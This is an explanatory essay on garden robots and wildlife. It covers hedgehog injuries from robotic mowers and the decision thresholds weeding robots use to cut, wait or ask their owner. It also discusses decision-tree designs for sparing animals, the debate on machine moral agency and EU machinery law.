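Injured hedgehogs found by people provide evidence from real gardens, although it is hard to interpret. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported over 16 months by 71 sources, mostly small care centres. Vets or carers put down 115 of the animals, and another 60 died in care. These deaths make up 47 per cent of all cases, and 59 per cent of those with a known outcome. Some hedgehogs had lost noses, eyes, feet or whole legs. About two thirds of those with severed body parts and a known outcome died, and the survivors were irreversibly harmed even if they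 later returned to the wild.

Berger could not identify the tools that had caused the cuts, but some clues point to robots. German noise rules forbid most powered garden tools on Sundays and at night but exempt robotic mowers. If string trimmers caused most of the injuries, people should find fewer hedgehogs with fresh cuts on Sundays. Berger found no such drop. However, people spend more time in their gardens at weekends and may notice more injured animals then, and the differences between days were small enough to be due to chance. The data are consistent with robots causing many of these injuries but do not prove it.

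The number of reported cases rose between 2022 and 2023. Robotic mowers were becoming more common, but more people were also hearing about Berger's project, which collected its reports through a Facebook group. Many large care centres did not take part because they were too busy. The 370 cases therefore cannot be used to calculate the number of injuries per garden or per mower.

At least 60 per cent of the hedgehogs had been injured more than 12 hours before anyone found them, but these animals were no more likely to die than those found sooner. This is probably because hedgehogs with fatal wounds often die under a hedge before anyone sees them, so those found late are the ones that could survive that long. A mower may therefore have hit hedgehogs even if its owner finds no injured ones on the lawn.

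### Mowing by day

Rasmussen and colleagues advise owners to run robotic mowers only in daylight and to check the lawn for animals first. The first study lists hedgehogs, young hares, fledglings and amphibians as the animals to look for. Daytime mowing might largely remove the risk to hedgehogs, although some are active by day.

This advice is well founded, although nobody has measured how many injuries it prevents. Hedgehogs are mostly nocturnal, so mowing only by day reduces encounters whatever the mower's blades or sensors are like. It is also little trouble for the owner, who can cut the grass the next morning instead. Checking the lawn is less dependable, because a small animal in the grass is easy to overlook and another may arrive after the owner has gone indoors.

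Some owners can keep their mowers from running at night by changing a setting. Husqvarna's parks the mower from sunset to sunrise. Its mowers also drive for five seconds after leaving the charging station before the blades start, which gives an animal sheltering underneath time to get away. Hedgehogs rarely ran from the approaching mower in the Danish tests, so this delay probably helps most when the mower drives away from the animal.

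Cameras could make the timing less important if they worked well enough. Husqvarna launched camera-equipped mowers in 2026 and says they avoid objects on the lawn "even during the night when hedgehogs are most active". It also presents the camera as a solution to the danger to juveniles. The company gives no detection rate to support either claim, and the 2023 collision tests included no mower with a camera. The camera model's poor result in 2020 is weak evidence of how newer systems perform.

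An owner who trusts such a camera may start running the mower at night. If the camera spotted 95 per cent of hedgehogs and night mowing led to 50 times as many encounters as day mowing, the mower would still hit two and a half times as many hedgehogs at night as a mower without a camera would by day. Until tests show how often cameras miss hedgehogs in the dark, it is safer to mow only by day and use the camera as an extra precaution.

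In Germany, animal protection groups petitioned for a ban on running robotic mowers at night. According to Berger, all these efforts had failed by late 2023, partly because there was too little data on the extent of the injuries. Berger argues that night mowing should end immediately because animal welfare law does not allow suffering that an alternative would avoid. Berger's figures cannot show that robots are reducing the hedgehog population, but this argument does not require such proof.

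### Pets and other wildlife

There is little evidence on how robotic mowers affect pets. PetBook reports that the animal welfare organisation Four Paws warns that the mowers endanger cats and small dogs, and sensibly advises keeping pets indoors while the mower runs. The warning is not evidence of how often such injuries happen or how serious they are. The hedgehog tests can't be used to estimate this for cats, because a cat is taller, heavier and much more likely to run.

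Tortoises may be at greater risk than hedgehogs. *Mycotic Diseases in Chelonians*, a veterinary review of fungal infections in turtles and tortoises, lists mowers among the main causes of shell fractures and skin wounds in tortoises, along with vehicles, falls and attacks by dogs and other predators. Fungi can then infect the damaged tissue. The review does not separate robotic mowers from other kinds. But a tortoise is too slow to outrun a mower, and if it withdraws into its shell, it stays in the machine's path as a motionless hedgehog does.

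Records from an Australian wildlife hospital suggest that reptiles are also the wild animals to watch for when mowing by day. In *The impact of human activities on Australian wildlife*, Taylor-Brown, Booth and colleagues (2019) analysed 31,626 admissions between 2006 and 2017. Machines such as mowers, trimmers and chainsaws had injured 141 of the animals, and 104 of these were reptiles, including 40 carpet pythons. Eight of the 106 tree frogs admitted also had machine injuries. Cars had injured almost 11,000 animals, so machines were a minor cause of admission overall. But the analysis left out animals that were dead on arrival, and a blade is more likely than most hazards to kill a small frog or lizard outright.

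Many lizards bask and hunt in daylight, so a schedule that protects hedgehogs may have the mower running when lizards are on the lawn. The hedgehog studies tested no reptiles or amphibians, so they can't be used to compare the two risks. A small lizard or frog may fit under the blades, as most of the juvenile hedgehogs did, but it would no longer fit if it jumped or raised its head while the mower was over it.

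## When to act, wait or ask

A robot weeding a mixed bed will come across plants it cannot identify with certainty. It can cut such a plant, leave it for another day, or ask the owner. How sure it should be before it cuts depends on how bad the consequences of each choice would be if that choice turned out to be wrong.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a plant is wanted, C the cost of killing a wanted plant, and W the cost of leaving a weed. Cutting is a mistake only if the plant is wanted, so its expected cost is pC. Leaving the plant is a mistake only if it is a weed, which gives an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Cutting is therefore the cheaper choice when

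pC < (1 − p)W, or equivalently p < W / (W + C)

If killing a wanted plant is 50 times as bad as leaving a weed (C = 50, W = 1), the robot should cut a plant only when the chance that it is wanted is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. It should therefore spare a seedling that is 97 per cent likely to be a weed, because the chance that it is wanted is 3 per cent. Cutting every plant that is probably a weed would be right only if both mistakes were equally bad.

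Setting W to 1 assumes that the robot gets only one chance. Most garden robots come back the next day, and a weed does little damage in one more day. If W is only 0.1 for a one-day wait and the robot will be able to identify the plant tomorrow, the threshold falls to 0.1/50.1, or about 0.2 per cent, which reflects the option value of waiting.

The lower figure is right only if tomorrow's picture is certain to identify the plant. If the picture does so with probability r, and the robot cuts anyway when it doesn't, the threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + rC), which is back at 2 per cent when r is one in ten. So a robot that would otherwise cut a seedling near the 2 per cent mark should wait only if another day has a better than one-in-ten chance of identifying it. The chance is probably higher than that for a seedling about to open its first true leaves, but probably not for a full-grown tuft of grass.

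The formula also needs both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that withhold one of them. The correct answer is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, because the threshold can't be calculated without it. A household robot is often in this position. A farmer can estimate the value of a beet, but a manufacturer can't know whether a young plant is one of forty marigolds or the only cutting from a grandmother's rose. If the cutting is worth 5,000 units, its threshold is 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the marigold's. A single factory setting will therefore be wrong for some plants in most gardens, unless owners can mark the ones they can't replace.

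### Twenty passes over the same seedling

A robot that comes back every day loses little by waiting, but each pass is another chance to make a mistake. If errors by its classifier give a seedling a 5 per cent chance of being killed on each of 20 independent passes, the seedling has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of surviving them all. A classifier that always errs on the same plants would kill 5 per cent of the seedlings on the first pass and none after that. A test on single pictures would give both classifiers the same score.

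A robot that records where each plant stands could wait for several "weed" results in a row before it cuts. The table shows the share of wanted seedlings lost over 20 passes if the classifier mistakes 5 per cent of them for weeds on each pass.

| Rule for cutting | Errors independent on each pass | Errors always on the same plants |
|---|---|---|
| After the first "weed" result | 64% | 5% |
| After three "weed" results in a row | 0.2% | 5% |

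The second rule delays each correct cut by two days, a loss of 0.2 in the units above. It almost eliminates random errors, such as those from a passing shadow, but does not protect a red-leaved lettuce that looks like a weed in every light. Real classifiers make both kinds of error, and a designer can measure the proportion of each by photographing the same seedlings on several days.

Without such a record, the robot's error rate on each pass would have to stay below about 0.26 per cent to keep the loss over 20 passes to 5 per cent.

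### Probabilities the robot can use

A threshold of 2 per cent is useful only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about two in a hundred of the seedlings it rates as 2 per cent likely to be wanted really are wanted. *A Survey of Computer Vision Technologies In Urban and Controlled-environment Agriculture* (2022) notes that the accuracy of neural networks is frequently lower than the probability they assign to their answers. Suppose that seedlings rated 99 per cent likely to be weeds are in fact weeds only 95 per cent of the time. The robot cuts them all, with an average loss of 2.5 per plant, compared with 0.95 if it had left them.

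The survey lists several repairs, including temperature scaling. The designer divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the stated probabilities match how often the network is right on labelled pictures it was not trained on. This is quick, but the probabilities stay accurate only for a similar mix of plants. If half the seedlings in those pictures were wanted, but nine in ten are wanted in the owner's bed, a seedling rated 1 per cent likely to be wanted is actually about 8 per cent likely to be. A robot that cuts any seedling rated below 2 per cent would wrongly cut it.

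Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) argue in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* that a robot choosing between acting and holding back mainly needs to rank its predictions correctly by how likely they are to be wrong, so calibration may matter less than it seems. They compared seven measures of uncertainty on recordings of human activities. On one dataset, acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5 to 19.9 per cent, while replacing one common measure with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A designer with limited time should therefore work on the confidence threshold for acting before trying a more elaborate measure.

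I think calibration still matters in a garden, because ranking seedlings by how doubtful they are does not show where the 2 per cent mark lies. Gaus and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and here one is 50 times as bad. In their results, even the most confident tenth of predictions had an error rate ten times what the threshold allows, so acting only on confident predictions is not enough to make a weak classifier safe.

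### Plants that were never in the training data

An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it was trained on. If those are lettuce, carrot and five weeds, it has to classify a self-sown foxglove as one of the seven. We might hope it would at least spread its probabilities widely enough that none reached the threshold for cutting.

Gaus and colleagues tested this hope by keeping a fifth of the activity classes out of training. On one dataset, average confidence was 73.8 per cent for the unseen classes and 66.3 per cent for the familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the unseen activities looked enough like familiar ones to be confidently mistaken for them. A robot could make the same mistake with a wanted but unfamiliar seedling that resembles a common weed. Requiring more confidence before acting would not help in such a case, because the robot would start to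 spare familiar weeds before it spared the seedling.

Researchers have worked for a decade on getting plant recognition software to reject unfamiliar pictures. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a contest in which teams trained their software on 1,000 species. Many of the test pictures showed other species, and some might not have shown plants at all, so the software had to reject them. More recently, in *WeedNet*, Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,593 weed species and added a separate detector, which told familiar from unfamiliar pictures with 89.6 per cent accuracy. When a picture is unfamiliar, the software can prompt the user to consult an expert.

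WeedNet is least accurate on unfamiliar pictures and young plants, where accuracy matters most for a weeding robot. It correctly identified 91 per cent of its own test pictures, but only 26 to 72 per cent in nine outside collections before further training. In a collection sorted by growth stage, it correctly identified 34 per cent of the youngest plants and 54 per cent of the middle group. Retraining on pictures from that collection raised the figure for the youngest to 89 per cent, but few households could supply such pictures of their own beds.

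A robot may identify a plant correctly without knowing whether the owner wants it. Some gardeners, for example, grow purslane for salad. The owner could name the plants to remove and have the robot leave everything else. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) presents a model that searches a picture for whatever plant the user names. In selected examples, it located creeping thistle and other plants that did not appear in the later stages of its training. These examples don't show how often it would pick the wrong plant. Still, leaving unnamed plants alone is a good default for a garden because it helps protect plants the owner hasn't thought about.

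### Holding back with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The designer sets aside labelled pictures of each class and scores how poorly the network's output fits the true label. The simplest score is one minus the probability the network gave to that label. For each class, the designer then finds the cut-off that 90 per cent of the scores stay below. For a new picture, the software keeps every class whose score is below its cut-off. If the new pictures come from the same population as those set aside, the set will contain the true class at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the network is inaccurate.

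In *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to a set of 510,600 pictures from 21 European farms and compared three rules for opening a spray nozzle.

| Spray when "weed" is | Weeds sprayed | Sprayed pictures that showed a weed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the set | 90% | 63% |
| The most plausible class in the set | 76% | 75% |
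| The only class in the set | 70% | 83% |

Melki and colleagues' guarantee applies to the first rule and protects the farmer against missed weeds, but it does not protect the crop from mistaken spraying. The pictures wrongly marked for spraying showed either bare soil or crop plants. On ten farms that supplied no training pictures, an average of 53 per cent of the pictures marked for spraying contained a weed, and on the worst farm only 32 per cent did. The guarantee also failed on some of these farms, and on one the rule caught only 78 per cent of the weeds.

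The third rule gives the crop a guarantee, although Melki and colleagues don't present it that way. Under this rule, a picture of a beet can lead to spraying only if the set leaves out "beet", which happens for at most 10 per cent of beets. Careful spraying would need a much lower limit. Capping the loss at 2 per cent takes at least 49 labelled pictures of each wanted kind of plant, and capping it at 0.2 per cent takes at least 499, more than any household will collect for a single rose.

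Such a cap also differs from the action threshold. The cap limits the share of wanted plants that the robot strikes, while the threshold limits the chance that a plant it strikes is wanted. In a bed of 1,900 lettuces and 100 weeds, a robot that hit 2 per cent of the lettuces and 90 per cent of the weeds would strike 38 lettuces and 90 weeds, so nearly 30 per cent of the plants it struck would be lettuces.

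### What a question is worth

Sometimes the owner knows what the robot can't work out. If the owner always answers correctly, a question saves the expected cost of whatever the robot would otherwise have done. With C = 50 and W = 1, this gives:

| Chance that the plant is wanted | Expected cost of cutting | Expected cost of leaving | Most that a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
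| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 45.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most valuable question is about the plant at the 2 per cent threshold. At even odds the robot should leave the plant alone, and the answer would only save it from sparing a weed. Many systems instead rank questions by how much uncertainty they remove, as *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) does for a robot that helps with tasks such as cooking. That ranking would put the 50 per cent plant first.

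In the table, asking a question never prevents a loss greater than that of leaving one weed, and most people would mind an interruption more than that. If waiting a day adds a loss of only 0.1 and will probably settle the matter, asking is worth even less. A garden robot should therefore ask only about doubts that time won't resolve. Some of these questions are worth a good deal because the robot can reuse the answer. For example, one reply about a red-leaved lettuce can protect the whole row on every later pass.

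*Open-Ended Goal Inference* also treats an interruption as highly disruptive just after a previous question and steadily less so as time passes. For a garden, this suggests sending one message in the evening with several photographs rather than a message for each seedling. If the number of questions is limited, the robot should choose them carefully. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, robots identifying objects got better results when they used estimated uncertainty to choose what to ask about than when they confirmed objects at random or confirmed every one, whatever the limit on questions.

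### Robots that ask too much

KnowNo, a well-known method for deciding when a robot should ask, has a language model propose several actions and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to remove the implausible ones. The robot acts if one action remains and asks if more than one does. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo does nothing to make the question easy to answer. The choice of question matters because a gardener who can't tell a foxglove seedling from a dock may still know whether anyone sowed something where it is growing.

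Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, give a robot arm a third option, which is to ask a person to take over the movement if the only answer left in the set is "none of the above". They found that poor probabilities lead to too many questions, because the conformal step compensates for an overconfident model by keeping more answers in the set. Having the model reason step by step before scoring its options made this problem worse, and some versions asked for clarification nearly every time.

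With better probabilities, the arm needed much less help. In a task of putting a cup in the right bin, human help took up 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 per cent when disagreement between several networks triggered the request. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step because they considered answering easier than steering the arm. That is fair when someone is standing beside the robot, but too low a count when a garden robot has to wait for an owner who is in a meeting.

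A language model left to decide when to ask may ignore the penalties involved. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, gave six small open models a simulated robot's failures to diagnose. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. The simulated human answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, unhelpfully 15 per cent and wrongly 5 per cent. The average penalty is therefore 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, where p is now the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right. The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so a robot that is right less often should ask.

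Pathak and Krishna varied the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10 units. The six models they examined most closely would have done best to stop asking at a penalty of about 5, but none followed that policy. Three asked every time at every penalty, and another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no use for deciding when to ask either. One gave 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100 even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties. Larger models may do better, but designers can follow this advice with little effort.

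Asking was still worthwhile, because a single reply raised the accuracy of four models from no better than always guessing the most common cause to between 70 and 81 per cent. Those replies used the exact words of the listed options. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased them as a person might, accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent for one model and from 77 to 48 per cent for another. A robot could misinterpret an instruction such as "leave the feathery ones" in the same way, so a photograph with "keep" and "remove" buttons is safer than a conversation.

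The owner may also be on holiday and not reply. In a simulation by Gaus and colleagues, a robot that drove straight on when uncertain had many more collisions than one that waited safely. A weeding robot that gets no reply should leave the plant in place.

### Default rules in four machines

The designers of four existing weeders have decided, mostly without calculating a probability, what happens to a plant that may or may not be a weed. Their choices also determine who has to prevent mistakes.

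| Machine | What it does with a plant nobody planned for | What protects a wanted plant | Who has to prevent the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertill | Cuts it if it is short | Its height or a metal guard | The owner, seedling by seedling |
| FarmDroid FD20 | Hoes it | A recorded seed position | The maker, through accurate sowing and steering |
| Farming Revolution W4 | Hoes it if the classifier calls it a weed | The classifier, or a retreat to the space between rows | The maker, through training |
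| KULT-iSelect | Spares it if it is on a list and sparse | The classifier and the list | Whoever trains the classifier and writes the list |

Tertill has no plant classifier. According to Tertill's *FAQs*, the robot turns away from any plant tall enough to touch its sensors, and its string trimmer cuts any plant it passes over. The height limit is about 5 centimetres, so the owner has to start with a weed-free bed. The company explained in Robohub's *Tertill* (2017) that cheap cameras could not yet reliably tell weed seedlings from crop seedlings. Joe Jones, the inventor, told ASME that putting a collar around every seedling was "not too much of a burden" in a typical American garden of 100 square feet, but would not work on 1,000 acres of corn.

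This rule is reasonable as long as the owner puts a guard around every wanted seedling. A short plant without a guard is then almost certainly a weed, and the owner has in effect supplied the probability that the robot can't calculate. The rule fails when the owner forgets a guard or doesn't notice a self-sown poppy. Such a seedling might survive one cut, but repeated cutting makes the harm irreversible. Tertill works for 60 to 90 minutes on a typical day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*, and its makers rely on repeated cutting to exhaust plants that regrow.

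In a home trial, Weigel (2021, *Can a Robot Weed Your Garden?*) found that the Tertill robot harmed none of the wanted plants but failed to control tall weeds. The first test bed had no short plants that needed guards, so the lack of harm is weak evidence about seedlings. Weigel used two $20 packs of guards just to keep the robot from wandering off. After about three weeks the bed was noticeably weedier because the robot left alone any weed that had outgrown its height limit, and the owner had to pull those weeds by hand.

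FarmDroid requires less work per plant. Teagasc, Ireland's farm advisory authority, says the farmer enters the field boundary, row spacing and plant density, and the software calculates each seed's position. The robot also stops and notifies the farmer if anything deviates from its settings, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Fully Automatic Solar Panel Driven Field Robot* (2022). A seed that has rolled out of place doesn't change any setting, so this stop would probably not save it. In a garden, a robot that works this way would treat lettuces from a nursery tray as bare ground unless somebody entered the position of each one.

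Gerhards and colleagues report that when the W4 fails to identify the crop row, it hoes only between the rows, along the recorded sowing lines. This is a sensible fallback because it leaves some weeds but spares the beets. However, the robot uses it only when it loses the whole row. If it finds the row but confidently labels a beet as a weed, it still hoes there, which may be how the W4 lost so many beets. A fallback for single plants would keep the blade out of the row wherever the chance of hitting a beet exceeded the threshold.

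KULT-iSelect is the only one of the four with a rule for sparing weeds. Its software sorts plants into crops, problematic weeds, and rare or beneficial weeds. The last group has seven species, including cornflower, common poppy and corncockle. The hoe leaves these standing where there is less than one plant per square metre. In terms of the formula, the designers have raised C for these species and assumed that W is small while they are sparse. The trial hardly tested the rule, because seven species that were not on the list made up 95 per cent of the weeds in that field.

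The density limit removes protection from a thriving patch of corncockle, even though that patch would shed the most seed. A farmer has a reason to accept this, since a dense patch competes with the beets. A gardener might want the reverse and would need to be able to change both the limit and the list. If an orchid that isn't on the list comes up in the row, its survival depends on the classifier, which has no class for it.

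## Written rules for sparing animals

The designers of the KULT-iSelect hoe protect cornflowers by putting them on a list. Designers can write similar rules for animals. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, proposes that they also write down the reason for each rule. Machine ethics studies whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account.

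A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. In Bendel's annotated version, the designer adds comments that justify the questions. These must include moral comments and can also cover cost or safe operation.

The designer first narrows the machine's job to a single task, such as vacuuming or braking, and sets a goal, such as saving lives or preventing injuries. The designer then lists the actions the machine can take, and after that writes the questions that lead to them. Every question must be unambiguous and answerable from the machine's sensor data. Bendel considers 10 to 20 questions manageable. Finally, the designer checks the decision tree for loops and dead ends.

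One of Bendel's examples is a car that brakes for any person in its lane but treats animals according to their size and rarity. It ignores insects and molluscs, because a car that braked for every insect would hardly move in summer. The stated reason is economic, so a critic can dispute it without guessing whether Bendel thinks insects don't matter.

### From a vacuum cleaner to a mower

Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, applies the method to a robot vacuum cleaner. An ordinary one sucks up spiders and beetles along with the crumbs, while LADYBIRD should spare beneficial insects. Its tree starts from normal vacuuming and looks for exceptions:

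1. Is anything in the robot's path? If not, it keeps vacuuming.
2. Is it an animal? If not, other considerations apply, such as whether it is a lost piece of jewellery.
3. How big is it? A cat is too large for the nozzle to suck in, but a ladybird is not.
4. What kind of animal is it? For a ladybird, the robot stops. It can also alert the owner or try to scare the animal away.

Some owners want the machine to remove spiders, woodlice and flies, so Bendel makes an exception for these and concedes that doing so contradicts the animal-friendly aim.

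Bendel recommends combining several methods to recognise a ladybird, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, pattern recognition detects the spots, and image recognition checks the whole animal.

The question about size doesn't work for a mower. A vacuum cleaner mainly endangers animals small enough for its nozzle, but a mower blade can also injure a hedgehog or a cat's paw. A mower passes over so many insects that it would never finish if it stopped for each one. The decision tree below therefore protects larger animals but not the smallest. It is an untested illustration, not one of Bendel's designs.

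| Question | If yes | If no | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it between sunset and sunrise? | Stay in the charging station | Go to 2 | Moral: hedgehogs feed at night. Economic: the grass can wait. |
| 2. Is anything other than grass in the path? | Go to 3 | Keep mowing | Economic: most of the lawn is clear. |
| 3. Is it certainly a leaf or other soft litter? | Keep mowing | Go to 4 | Moral: an uncut patch is better than a dead toad. |
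| 4. Is it certainly an insect, worm or slug? | Keep mowing | Go to 5 | Economic: a lawn holds too many to stop for. |
| 5. Was it there on the previous pass? | Stop the blades, turn away and send the owner a photograph | Stop the blades, turn away and leave the patch for another day | Moral: it may be a nest or an injured animal. Safety: a stone could break a blade. |

The mower can answer the first question with only a clock and the date. In questions 3 and 4, "certainly" should mean a specific probability. If killing a toad is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a patch uncut, the formula for the action threshold gives 1/1,001, so the mower should keep going only if the chance that the object is a toad is below about 0.1 per cent.

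### What Bendel's group built

Bendel's animal-friendly car and a camera drone that keeps its distance from birds are examples worked out on paper. LADYBIRD was also still a plan in the 2017 article. Bendel had published a design study in 2014, and in January 2017 the school advertised a project in which students would choose the sensors and build a prototype.

A year later, *Towards animal-friendly machines* (Bendel, 2018) reported that the school had developed several design studies and prototypes, each linked with an annotated decision tree. Robophilosophy's *13 Animal-Related Concepts and Artifacts* lists LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a mower project, among the prototypes. The overview gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that the group built prototypes but not that the prototypes reliably spare animals.

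### Does the robot choose, or its designer?

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that even a robot vacuum cleaner faces moral choices. Someone pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner can see a ladybird and steer round it, but nobody steers the robot, so whether the ladybird lives depends on how the machine works. If it is wrong to kill an animal without a reason, the outcome is a moral matter, however simple the machine.

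Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call a system an agent when people can neither predict nor control its behaviour. She rejects the objection that the designer makes the choice and the robot merely carries it out, because designers can't foresee everything their machines will do. Her main example is AlphaGo, a program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its programmers supplied the procedures by which it chose its moves but could not anticipate every move.

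This reply doesn't work well for a decision tree, because a designer can trace every path through it in advance. A designer who exempts slugs, for example, has decided what happens to them. The reply works better for the classifier that supplies the answers to the tree's questions. Nobody at the company decides that a hedgehog with its snout tucked in should count as a heap of leaves, but a trained network may still classify it that way. The network therefore partly determines which animals the designer's rule protects.

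Misselhorn also uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor. An "implicit ethical agent" has a value built into its construction, as in a mower with a guard over its blades. An "explicit ethical agent" recognises morally relevant facts and acts on them. LADYBIRD is arguably explicit, since its software should check whether an object is an animal and act on the result.

Even so, the robot isn't to blame when it kills an animal. Misselhorn holds that moral responsibility requires free will and intentionality, which such machines lack. She discusses the worry that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", where nobody intended a death, could have foreseen it or had control over the machine. I don't think there is such a gap when a mower injures a hedgehog at night, because published collision tests make the injury foreseeable and the owner could have kept the mower in its station.

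But the owner shouldn't take all the blame. Misselhorn finds it unfair to hold users fully responsible because they pressed a button, when the programmers' algorithms determine what the system does. Makers could take their share of the responsibility by selling mowers with night running switched off, which would protect more hedgehogs than a warning in the manual.

### Which animals to spare, and what to do about slugs

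Bendel argues for sparing ladybirds because many people like them, some consider them lucky, and they eat aphids. A rule based on popularity would leave out toads, but Bendel accepts in an earlier article that ugly animals can deserve protection too, as can rare ones and those an ecosystem needs. Rarity and the capacity to suffer are better grounds for a rule about irreversible harm.

A reasonable minimum for a mower is to spare every mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian. There is good evidence that these animals can suffer, and a lawn usually has so few of them that stopping for them takes little time. The mower needs a different kind of rule for insects, such as leaving clover uncut while it is in flower, which protects bees without the mower having to detect them.

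People disagree about which animals matter, but Bendel does not see this as an obstacle, because in the house and garden the owner's morality can decide. Makers can sell different versions, much as shops sell fair-trade products beside ordinary ones. Misselhorn agrees that a household robot can follow its user's values if it affects only that person, but she wants generally binding rules where a machine's decisions concern the vital interests of other people.

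A hedgehog doesn't belong to the mower's owner, and it visits several gardens, so a household that switches off the protection could kill an animal its neighbours are trying to keep alive. The owner's preferences should therefore count for less with a hedgehog than with a spider in the living room.

Bendel accepts that people fight pests such as moths and cockroaches, and that even beneficial insects sometimes become a plague. Under the decision tree for the robot mower, the mower doesn't stop for slugs, but it doesn't seek them out either.

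A robot built to kill slugs would need a stricter rule. As with weeds, it should kill only the kinds its owner has named and spare any slug it can't identify. Some gardeners welcome the leopard slug, for example, because it sometimes eats other slugs.

Collecting the slugs alive in a container would be safer still. Bendel considers a similar container for ladybirds, from which the owner could release them outdoors. The machine would not have to stop, but collecting the insects might injure them. With slugs, the owner could check the catch before killing any, so most mistakes would still be reversible.

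### Animals that the rule misses

A rule to spare animals doesn't protect an animal that the sensors miss, and each extra question the robot must answer adds a chance of error. LADYBIRD spares an insect only if it correctly determines four things: that something is there, that it is an animal, that it is small, and that it is a kind to protect. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the insect has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9^4) of being spared. A robot that stopped for any object it detected would spare 90 per cent of insects, but it would also stop for crumbs.

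In daylight, the mower tree depends on three correct answers, and the chance of getting all three right is 73 per cent at the same error rate. Stricter thresholds in questions 3 and 4 would raise that figure, but they can't help an animal that the sensors fail to detect in question 2. Bendel acknowledges the problem of uncertain measurements and suggests looking at methods that calculate with probabilities instead.

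A list also omits what nobody thought of. A tree modelled on LADYBIRD would probably treat a clutch of eggs as an object. The mower tree leaves the eggs alone because it lists what the mower may run over instead of what it must spare. That default is safer, but it still lets the mower run over insects, including a queen bumblebee in spring, whose death prevents a whole colony.

Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the frame problem. Any new fact might bear on a decision, so no set of general rules can specify in advance which facts will matter. Misselhorn doesn't consider this fatal, because rules can still cover part of morality. A partial set should be enough for a mower, which can nearly always leave the grass uncut when no rule applies.

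A machine could instead learn moral behaviour from examples. Misselhorn would restrict this to tightly controlled laboratory conditions, because such a system's behaviour is hard to predict and explain. If a garden robot uses a decision tree, its maker can find the question that went wrong after an accident and change it.

Bendel notes that rules can also conflict with other parts of the software. Suppose the battery is nearly empty and a toad sits between the mower and its charging station. The decision tree covers mowing, but a separate program may control the drive home. The designer has to decide which program takes priority, and should at least have the blades stop during the drive.

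### What EU product law requires

Product law could oblige makers to protect animals, but the main EU law on machines does little to protect wild ones. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before sale. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing the current Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the amending law that adapts it to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026.

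The 2023 text of the Regulation aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property. Domestic animals include farm animals as well as pets. The Regulation aims to protect the environment only "where applicable", and its statement of aims does not mention wild animals.

Depending on the maker's risk assessment, autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, carry devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby, or do both. Obstacles count only if they could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine, and a hedgehog in front of a mower usually endangers none of these. A mower could therefore meet the requirement without detecting any hedgehogs. A pet tortoise would presumably count as a domestic animal, but a wild toad would not.

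Treating wild animals as part of the environment doesn't help much either. The EU Regulation's environmental design requirements apply only to machines that apply pesticides. The maker of a spraying robot must design it to put the pesticide on the target and prevent drift, and must test that it does. This may indirectly protect a frog beside the weed. Makers of mowers, hoes and laser weeders have no equivalent duty. National authorities can also act against a machine that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk to, "where applicable", the environment. It is unclear whether they could use this power to protect hedgehogs.

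The Regulation excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't apply to a vacuum cleaner such as LADYBIRD. Garden machinery has generally counted as machinery under the older directive.

The Regulation requires the European Commission to consider how reversible an injury would be when it decides which kinds of machine need a stricter approval procedure. This criterion covers only injuries to people, but lawmakers could extend it to animals.

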